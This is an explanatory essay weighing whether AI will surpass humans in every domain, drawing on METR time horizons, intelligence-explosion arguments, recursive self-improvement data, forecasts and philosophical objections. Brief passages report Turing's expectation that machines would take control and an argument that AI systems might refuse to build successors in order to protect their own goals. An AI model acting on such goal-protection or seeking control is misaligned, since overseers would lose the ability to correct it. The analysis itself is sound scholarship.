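After machines have passed humans in ten domains, the probability that they will pass humans in the next one is 92 per cent. The probability that they will do so in all of the next ten is only 52 per cent, and in all of the next hundred it is about 10 per cent.

The domains where machines succeeded early are a biased sample of all domains, which further weakens the induction. In chess, Go and much of mathematics and programming, a computer can easily check answers. Klowden and Tao observe that developers often reduce a model's errors by surrounding it with independent tests and checks, without improving its grasp of the task. Far fewer such checks are available when someone has to decide whether a grieving friend wants advice or company.

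Persuasion is a partial exception. Nobody can verify an argument the way Lean verifies a proof, but AI systems still out-persuaded elite debaters. So machines improve more slowly when their work is hard to check, but they don't always stop improving. Engineers can also make a domain easier to check, as mathematicians did when they began writing proofs in a language computers can read.

### Extending the trend to a year of work

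METR's time horizons make the induction more exact. In early 2026, METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working year of 50 weeks at 40 hours is 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long. Since 2⁷ is 128, the horizon has to double about seven times to reach a working year.

If each doubling takes four months, close to several estimates from 2026, the total is about 28 months, which ends in the summer of 2028. If each takes seven months, METR's original estimate for the years since 2019, the total is about 49 months, which ends in the spring of 2030. METR's November measurements give a horizon of about 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach 2,000 hours in about 20 months, also in the summer of 2028. The two 2028 dates agree partly by luck, because METR had changed its tasks in between.

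The calculation doesn't depend much on the starting point. Sixteen hours was a lower bound, at the edge of what METR's tasks could measure, but if the true figure was 32 hours, it would take only one fewer doubling.

The required success rate matters much more. On the previous section's curve, horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. If these shorter horizons double at the same pace, they will reach a working year much later.

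| Success rate | Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| 80% | 4 hours | 9.0 | 36 months | 63 months |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 13.6 | 54 months | 95 months |

The calculation also assumes that real assignments resemble METR's tasks. Naam's estimates from inside Google and OpenAI were more than 30 times shorter than METR's trend implied. That gap is a little over five doublings, so it adds roughly 20 months at the faster pace and three years at the slower one. The delay is longer if horizons on real work also double more slowly.

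Projecting a constant doubling time means assuming that companies will keep adding computing power, money and data at roughly the present rate, and that a year's work differs from a day's work only in length. Over a year, people change their goals, fall out with colleagues and discover that they have been working on the wrong problem, and no benchmark tests machines on that. But horizons might also grow faster than projected once a system can plan and correct itself, because a person who can manage a six-month project doesn't need a new skill for the seventh month.

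Even if every assumption holds, the machine would succeed half the time at a certain kind of year-long project, mostly in software. That would be extraordinary, but the machine would not have surpassed people in every domain.

### The brain as proof of possibility

In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) gives two arguments that human-level AI is possible. His emulation argument treats the brain as a machine, a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. If people can eventually simulate such a system closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, a simulated brain will be as capable as a person. His evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

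Both arguments concern what a system does. Chalmers sets aside whether a machine would understand anything or be conscious, because one that produced superintelligent results would transform the world either way. Critics who say no machine could match the brain's results have to deny either that the brain is a mechanical system or that people can build another system that does the same things.

The evolutionary argument has a less obvious weakness, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Intelligence might need so much luck that it evolves on only one planet in a billion billion. Anyone able to wonder how hard it is to produce would still live on a planet where it had evolved, so we can learn little about the difficulty from the fact that it evolved here.

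Proof that something is possible also doesn't show that it is near or affordable. We know from the sun that fusing hydrogen releases energy, and physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, but no fusion plant yet supplies electricity to the public.

An accurate copy of a brain would only match that brain. Chalmers calls a method of making intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, and neither is emulation, because making a copy of a person more faithful doesn't make it cleverer. So even if machines can match people, we need a further reason to think that abilities beyond the human level exist and that machines can reach them.

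### Is the human level a limit?

Chalmers points out that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to stop at the highest intelligence that physics allows. Human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither limit applies to a data centre.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists advantages that machines have over humans and that grow as computers improve. Machines can read several books in seconds, speed up their internal processing, hold far more in working memory and move to better hardware. Copying may matter most. A surgeon's trainees spend years learning part of what she knows, but an exact copy of an AI system has all its skills and memories at once. Identical copies can also learn directly from each other's experience.

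For these reasons, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least when groups of AI systems work together. They expect diminishing returns or limits on computing power to determine where progress stops, and that point could be far above the human level.

The argument relies on Genewein and colleagues' estimate of computing growth. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which they round down to ten. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years. They don't claim that the trend will last that long, and they add that ability might rise only linearly while effective compute grows exponentially.

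Costs could keep falling even if spending stopped growing. Improvements in hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a fixed AI workload to a quarter or less each year. At a quarter each year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 in six years. This matters for definitions like the one AI Impacts uses, which require machines to be cheaper than people as well as better.

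More computing doesn't help with everything. Thinking faster won't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. People also already do some tasks as well as they can be done. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine can be better at it than a careful adult. The claim that machines will be better at every task is therefore strictly false, but only because of tasks that hardly anyone cares about. Machines could still surpass people wherever there is room to improve.

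The human level can also rise, since people do better work with better tools. Genewein and colleagues note that if people could use any tool, they could match a superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. To rule this out, they compare superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology.

### Machines that design machines

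Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore thought people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*, though Butler had called that outcome absurd. Turing didn't say that the machines would redesign themselves.

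In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

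Good's argument shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not by how much. Chalmers rebuilt it in a form that exposes the gap. In his terms, AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than any person, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows, provided that no "defeater" gets in the way:

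1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

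The emulation and evolutionary arguments support premise 1. Premise 2 relies on extendible methods, because developers can usually improve a program or train it further. Premise 3 is Good's argument. Chalmers shows that it depends on his "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Both sequences are consistent with Good's claim that each machine designs a better one.

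Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. He notes that Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. That example is less convincing than it looks, because Turing also built on the work of earlier logicians, and many equally clever people have invented nothing comparable.

How long each generation takes also matters. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined AI systems whose speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then six months, then three, and so on. Those intervals add up to four years, when speed would become infinite if physics allowed it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth of this kind is impossible unless the time per generation rapidly approaches zero. If training and testing a new system always took at least three months, the 49 generations above would take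 more than twelve years. That is fast by historical standards, but it gives people time to react.

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three groups. Structural obstacles would stop intelligence from amplifying itself, because intelligence is already near its upper limit, because people can't build anything more intelligent than themselves, or because each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one.

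Correlation obstacles, or weak links between abilities, would let one ability improve rapidly without the others. Chalmers points out that the argument for an intelligence explosion can start from any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. But the argument then covers other abilities only as far as they improve along with programming, which might include scientific skill but not wisdom. Anyone who argues from an intelligence explosion to "every domain" has to establish that connection for each domain.

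Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, can be circumstances, such as a war or an energy shortage, or motives. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion, because people may decide not to build such systems, or the systems may decide not to build their successors. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* develops the second possibility. People have no reliable way to make a more capable system share their goals, and an AI system considering whether to build a more capable successor would face the same problem. This argument applies only to systems that want to protect their own goals, and a company could still order an obedient system to build a successor.

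### How much AI research do machines do?

Machines now take part in AI research, so researchers can look for signs that the loop has begun. But people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. According to METR (2026), some apply it whenever AI systems feed into building better ones, and others only to growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a useful standard between these extremes. Each system has to help build a successor that is better at making improvements, so that the next gain of similar size takes less work or the same resources produce a larger gain. This also has to continue from one system to the next.

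The companies' own figures have risen fast. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though its own models made the ratings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several other measures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by its own models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

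These figures show that machines do much more of the work, but they are weak evidence of how much faster the research goes. More lines of code may not mean better code, and computing is an input to research rather than a result. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but people are bad at judging their own productivity. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes helping with research, which AI systems have done, from a sustained and highly autonomous process of improvement, which they have not yet demonstrated.

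Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how strong the feedback would have to be. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power, and call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In a simplified form, their condition is

*r* × *e* × *k* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that efficiency and effort both roughly triple each year, so *r* is about 1. Epoch AI's index measures ability, and *k* describes how the index responds to more efficient algorithms. An estimate of 6.5 for *k* means that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point of ability is *e*.

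With these values, *e* has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. At that threshold, a model one point better would add 15 per cent to research effort. This would make algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which would add roughly another point. Below the threshold, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

To estimate what each point is actually worth, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If researchers went from no benefit to being four times as productive over those 16 points, each point was worth about 9 per cent, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, so each point was probably worth less. To reach the threshold, researchers would have had to become about nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

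The conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the efficiency of the whole process of building a model grows tenfold each year, not threefold. Using that figure raises *r* to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculate. But OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that research effort has also grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and they think the benefit per point is increasing. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

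Several things could weaken the loop before it gets that far. New algorithms need testing, which takes computing power that ideas can't replace. Good training data may run short. If AI speeds up only one part of the work, the other parts will limit overall progress. A program already running at half its maximum possible speed can only double it. Cunningham and colleagues add that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

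But the simple condition leaves out that an AI company whose products improve can earn more and buy more chips. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that research can also speed up even if each improvement takes more work, because many more researchers, human or artificial, can work in parallel.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam doubts that such an explosion is under way and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. But OpenAI's estimate of how many two-to-four-hour tasks its agents complete doubled between March and September, so the answer depends heavily on which tasks one counts.

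Even a self-sustaining acceleration could leave many domains behind. Cunningham and colleagues think it would probably begin with tasks that are easy to check, such as designing algorithms, and might stay limited to them for some time. Mathematics and software would then improve quickly while messier work improved slowly. This would be an example of Chalmers's correlation obstacle. The obstacle isn't necessarily permanent, since a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every domain.

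### What forecasters expect

Earlier forecasts that gave dates have a poor record. Chalmers reports that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and that Yudkowsky once predicted a singularity by 2021. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Four groups publish forecasts that people often quote together. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of experts and superforecasters. AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, builds a model that relies heavily on METR's time horizons. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part.

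| Source | What has to happen | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
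| AI Futures, model of December 2025 | AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company | Early 2030s |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and masters an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder conversation test and tests of knowledge and programming, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |

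The Forecasting Research Institute's middle date of 2050 applies only if most of its panel come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median panellist gave that an 80 per cent chance. Half of 80 is 40, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of such agreement by 2050, and an even chance only after that.

Different definitions explain some of the spread. The two Metaculus dates come from similar crowds, and the date for the harder set of tests is about four years later. Coding is only one occupation, so AI Futures could be right about coding even if machines don't surpass people at everything until the 2040s.

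But definitions can't explain all of the difference, since the two nearly identical AI Impacts milestones are 69 years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves out physical work, which should make its milestone easier, but its experts still gave a later date than the AI researchers gave for machines doing every task. Its demanding 90th-percentile standard may account for part of this. The two organizations also surveyed different people, three years apart, and opinions can shift quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the middle date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

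Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much AI will speed up its own development. AI Futures expects automated coders to accelerate AI research, so it expects much broader abilities to follow within a few years. People who doubt this acceleration can accept the same date for automated coding and still expect the broader abilities decades later. Cunningham and colleagues cite two forecasts that illustrate the difference. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Both forecasts could be right, because a machine could build its successor without being much faster than people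 at it.

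## Is there any human ability that no machine could have?

Philosophers and mathematicians have argued for almost four centuries that some human ability is beyond any machine, but nobody has proved it. A proof would refute premise 4 of the argument for supersession, because machines could then improve forever without superseding people in every domain. The arguments below concern only what machines can do, not whether a machine that did everything well would understand anything, be alive or be conscious.

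### Descartes's two tests

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and proposed two tests that would expose them. A machine might utter words, but it could never arrange them into a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. It might do some things better than people but would fail at others, because he thought a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each action, whereas reason is a universal instrument that works in any situation.

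Descartes found it inconceivable that a machine could hold even a dull conversation, but LLMs appear to do so, as Pizzochero and Dellaferrera point out in *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025). In another study that year, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to chat by text with a person and a program for five minutes and then decide which was which. When the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, people took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, though the conversations were short.

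His reason for expecting machines to fail the test of action was refuted much earlier. In 1936 Turing described a single machine that could carry out any procedure if someone gave it the right instructions, and modern computers work on this principle. The same chips can play chess and translate contracts. The test is still hard, however, because a single machine has to pass all of it, and no system can yet both draft a contract and unblock the sink in a house it has never seen.

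### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules for arithmetic leaves some statements that the rules can neither prove nor disprove. (Rules are consistent if they never prove both a statement and its opposite.) The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), argued that people can therefore do something no machine can. Their argument goes roughly like this:

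1. Suppose a machine can prove exactly the statements of arithmetic that a human mathematician can prove. It follows fixed rules, so its proofs all belong to some formal system, *F*.
2. Gödel's method produces a statement about numbers, *G*, that in effect means "*F* cannot prove *G*".
3. If *F* proved *G*, it could also confirm that this proof exists, which is what *G* denies, so *F* would contradict itself. If *F* is consistent, then, it cannot prove *G*.
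4. *G* is therefore true, and the mathematician can see this by following the reasoning above.
5. The mathematician can prove something the machine can't, which contradicts step 1. The same reasoning works for any machine, so no machine can match the mathematician.

The mistake is in step 4. The mathematician has shown only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, she needs to know that *F* is consistent, but *F* is an enormous system that captures everything she could ever prove. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, in reply to an earlier version of the argument. People can't prove their own consistency either, and sometimes they are inconsistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902, with his second volume at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to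 a contradiction.

Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them. But a program can also withdraw a statement when it finds a contradiction. Penrose relied on claims that mathematicians consider unassailable, but Frege was also confident of his laws, and they led to a contradiction.

Even a real limit of this kind might not matter much. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but that doesn't make them better thinkers than Lucas.

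Gödel's theorem applies only to systems that never contradict themselves. Turing had noticed this by 1947, when he said that a machine can't be intelligent if people expect it to be infallible. LLMs often contradict themselves, so the theorem doesn't limit which true statements they can produce. Their contradictions do mean that they can't always be right, but mathematicians make mistakes too.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that no computer could do a task, that the task would take too long, and that a machine couldn't learn it from a realistic amount of data. Lucas and Penrose make the first claim. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments are about learning, even when they seem to be about something else.

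### Dreyfus and the skilled body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill doesn't consist of following rules. A learner driver may change gear at a speed the instructor named, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road without consulting any rule. Writing the skill down would require rules for when to apply each rule, then further rules for applying those. He thought people escape this regress because they have bodies and needs and are already involved in a situation, so what matters in it stands out to them.

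Dreyfus was right about the method that most AI researchers used at the time. Some of them had expected a program to become world chess champion by 1968, but it took until 1997. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began writing down common sense by hand in a vast collection of facts and rules called Cyc. The project ran for decades without giving a computer the common sense of a child. The systems that eventually learned to converse did so from examples, not from hand-written rules about what to say. Physical skill has also been as hard to automate as Dreyfus expected.

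Dreyfus was wrong about what programs could do in several areas. In 1965 he mocked chess programs for playing worse than amateurs, and two years later he lost to one. He protested that he had only been describing the programs of the day. But he also thought that strong players see at once which part of the board matters, and he doubted that a program could do well by counting out moves. Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely that way, counting out about 200 million positions a second. In 1972 Dreyfus also listed translation and everyday language among the activities that no kind of program could handle, and programs now handle both well.

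Dreyfus later accepted that neural networks, which learn from examples, avoid the regress of rules, but he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had a similar body and needs. LLMs are evidence against this, since they have no bodies but can usually tell which of several possible meanings a speaker intends. A defender of Dreyfus could answer that LLMs learned from text written by people with bodies. That may explain this ability, but it would also mean that a machine can get the benefit of a body without having one.

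### Can mathematics model a mind?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that the obstacle is mathematics itself. The second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the core argument of the first, from 2022:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. To match human intelligence, a computer would therefore need an adequate model of the system that produces it, a human organism in its surroundings.
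3. That system is a complex system.
4. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
5. So no computer will ever match human intelligence.

Faster computers wouldn't help, because the argument is about models, not computing power. Smith says in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022) that a solution would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus.

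Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. The planets circling the sun are not complex in this sense, because a few equations describe them and nothing outside disturbs them much. The weather and the economy are. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, picks out the seven features that the book ascribes to complex systems:

- They evolve, and can gain new kinds of parts.
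- Their parts play different roles, which can change.
- Several basic physical forces act in them at once.
- Averages over their possible states don't predict the path they will take.
- A supply of energy keeps them from settling down.
- The boundary between them and their surroundings shifts.
- Tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones.

The October 2026 paper focuses on non-ergodicity, in which the average for one case followed over a long time differs from the average across many cases observed at once. The two averages match in an ergodic process such as throwing dice. A million throws of one die average about 3.5, and so does one throw each of a million dice.

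Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a gambler's money is equally likely to grow by a factor of 1.5 or shrink to 0.6 of what it was. The average factor is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

so the average holding in a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a gambler's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Per round, that is

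√0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5 per cent. If everyone starts with £100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about £13,150, but someone with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 pence. About six gamblers in seven have lost money, and a few extremely lucky ones account for the high average.

### Training data and the future

Landgrebe and Smith connect this with the way machines learn. Training adjusts a system to reduce its average error on *n* examples:

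(1/*n*) × (error on example 1 + … + error on example *n*)

Developers expect a system with a low average error on its examples to do well in use, which is a safe inference only if later cases come from the same distribution. A program trained on house prices during a boom may be badly wrong after a crash. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its surroundings never stop changing in this way, so the data a system receives in use will always differ from its training data, and a good score cannot guarantee that it will work well.

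The gamble gives this argument less support than it seems to. It is non-ergodic, but the odds never change, so anyone who watched enough rounds could learn them and calculate both averages, as above. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that real complex systems aren't so simple. Learning is hard when the process itself changes, which is a different property from non-ergodicity. Even without a guarantee, a system may still succeed.

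People also have no guarantee that what they have learned will apply to something new. Doctors who trained before 2019 had never seen a case of Covid-19, but much of what they knew about lungs and viruses still applied. Landgrebe and Smith say the brain can respond well to such processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But medical school, childhood and the evolution of her ancestors have all prepared a doctor's brain. All of that preparation happened in a finite past, so having only a finite past to learn from can't be what stops a machine from doing the same.

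Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they can't explain the difference by appealing to souls. Their explanation is closer to Dreyfus's. They argue that much of what people know is practical and unconscious, and that no training data for it could ever exist. That is plausible for the feel of a surgeon's knot, which nobody has written down, but a robot could collect its own data by tying knots and testing which ones hold.

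They also make the testable prediction that machines will fail on sequences of text absent from their training if researchers keep renewing their tests with material developers have not seen. Taken literally, this prediction has already failed, since most long questions people type into a chatbot are new as exact sequences. If the prediction is about new kinds of problems, the evidence is more mixed. Machines have done well on ARC puzzles, each of which has its own rule, but those puzzles share a format that developers can train for.

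To support their prediction, Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper in which Apple researchers gave models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions and failed completely at larger ones. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so fifteen discs take at least 32,767. Critics objected that some answers were too long for the models to print, and that some versions of another puzzle had no solution. Few people could write out 32,767 moves without a mistake either, but both people and the models could write a short program to do it.

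### The test of dialogue

Before chatbots became good, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, and so no program that implements one. Since AGI would have to be able to emulate human dialogue, they concluded that AGI was impossible.

Programs now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and in the persuasion experiments they changed people's minds more than elite debaters did. Landgrebe and Smith can say that this isn't a full emulation of dialogue. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, their 2024 reply to a symposium on the book, they wrote that LLMs model only the most frequent and regular patterns in their training text. But this makes the original claim much weaker, because if a partial model of dialogue is enough to beat expert debaters, the lack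 of a complete one doesn't limit performance as the argument requires.

They also concede that faulty benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified don't show that general intelligence in machines is impossible, though they think these tests undermine the evidence for it.

### What neural networks and computers can represent

Some defenders of AI answer Landgrebe and Smith with the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and other mathematicians proved in 1989. According to the theorem, a simple neural network with enough units can match any continuous function (a rule that turns inputs into outputs without sudden jumps) as closely as anyone likes, as long as the inputs stay within a bounded range. The defenders argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, some network can produce it.

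Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the theorem shows only that such a network exists, not that training would find it. Likewise, some arrangement of letters is a better novel than anyone has written, but knowing that doesn't help a novelist write it. They add that the theorem covers fixed functions with bounded inputs, whereas life is open-ended and what counts as the right response keeps changing.

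This second reply is weaker. The rule "give the name in the latest reliable news" can stay the same even when the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes. A way of learning can likewise stay fixed while its results change. If the input includes everything a person has experienced so far, their behaviour could be a fixed function of it even though they never face the same situation twice. A human life is also finite, so its inputs are bounded. None of this shows that anyone can find the function, so Landgrebe and Smith's first reply still applies.

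A different answer relies on a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He meant a quantum computer, because ordinary computers can't simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he wanted. If he was right and the brain is a finite physical system, such a computer could run the simulation that Chalmers's emulation argument requires.

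Landgrebe and Smith have three replies:

- The principle is a conjecture, and nobody has proved it. They argue in their book that modern physics doesn't support it, because its models are accurate mainly for artificial or highly idealised settings.
- A simulation needs the right equations and the exact starting state. For a brain, that means about 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all that.
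- Even a perfect simulation would follow only one path of one brain. It couldn't predict what an open environment will do next.

The reply about measurement is convincing against a plan to copy a brain particle by particle. But in it, Landgrebe and Smith say that they don't consider a complex system uncomputable once its dynamics are known. They claim that nobody can obtain the necessary model. That is a claim about what people can find out, and calling AGI "mathematically impossible" overstates it. The reply about a single path proves too little. A person is also one path of one brain and can't predict an open environment either, so a perfect simulation of a good nurse would be as good a nurse as the original.

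### Does a machine have to model a brain to match it?

Most of Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on step 2, that a machine can match human intelligence only by modelling the system that produces it. Existing machines give little support to this claim. A computer beat Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain, and a pocket calculator multiplies without anything like a schoolchild's working memory.

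Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a machine can emulate the mind only partially, as a forecast emulates the weather. But a partial model can be enough to surpass people. A forecast leaves out almost everything about the atmosphere, yet it predicts tomorrow's rain much better than an unaided human looking at the sky.

Simon, writing in the philosophy journal *Dialectica*, separates two arguments that the book combines. One is that people cope with complex surroundings, and that a machine could do so only with adequate models of them. Simon asks in what sense people cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes. If they cope using rough and often mistaken models, rough models are enough for a machine too. If such models are not enough, people don't cope.

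The other argument is that a machine would have to emulate the brain. Simon replies that we can model how hurricanes generally behave even if we can't predict where a particular one will come ashore. Similarly, a machine could have human-level intelligence without duplicating any particular person. He also doubts that a machine would need all seven features of complexity, and points out that some digital systems arguably have them anyway. For example, a neural network's internal settings keep changing during training and can get stuck at different values depending on where they started.

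Simon does think the argument causes trouble for people who hope to upload their minds to a computer, since an upload that is bound to differ from the original may not preserve the person. Astral Codex Ten's anonymous *Your Book Review* (2023) supports Landgrebe and Smith on one point: the roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have mapped all their connections but still can't fully model its behaviour. The reviewer nevertheless finds the book's conclusion too strong, because brains do much besides produce intelligence and nobody knows how much of that a machine would need. The reviewer also suggests that the argument might instead show that people can build complex intelligent systems but can never formally guarantee that they are safe.

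Other reviewers have been more favourable. The journal *Cosmos + Taxis* devoted its 2024 symposium to the book, and at least one contributor endorsed its argument outright.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that a computer could in principle think as people do, but they claim to prove that nobody can create such a system by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

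They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them, all free of errors. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She also knows that a suitable program exists, and she needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program *A* that does slightly better than guessing:

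Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation that takes up to *n* bits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those a person might show in that situation. If ten behaviours are possible and a person might show two of them, a random guess succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and *A* has to beat that by a small margin *ε*(*n*). The margin can shrink as situations become more complicated, but not too fast.

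Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the number of steps needed grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. If the number doubled with every extra bit, for instance, a situation described in 300 bits, less than a line of ordinary text, would need more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

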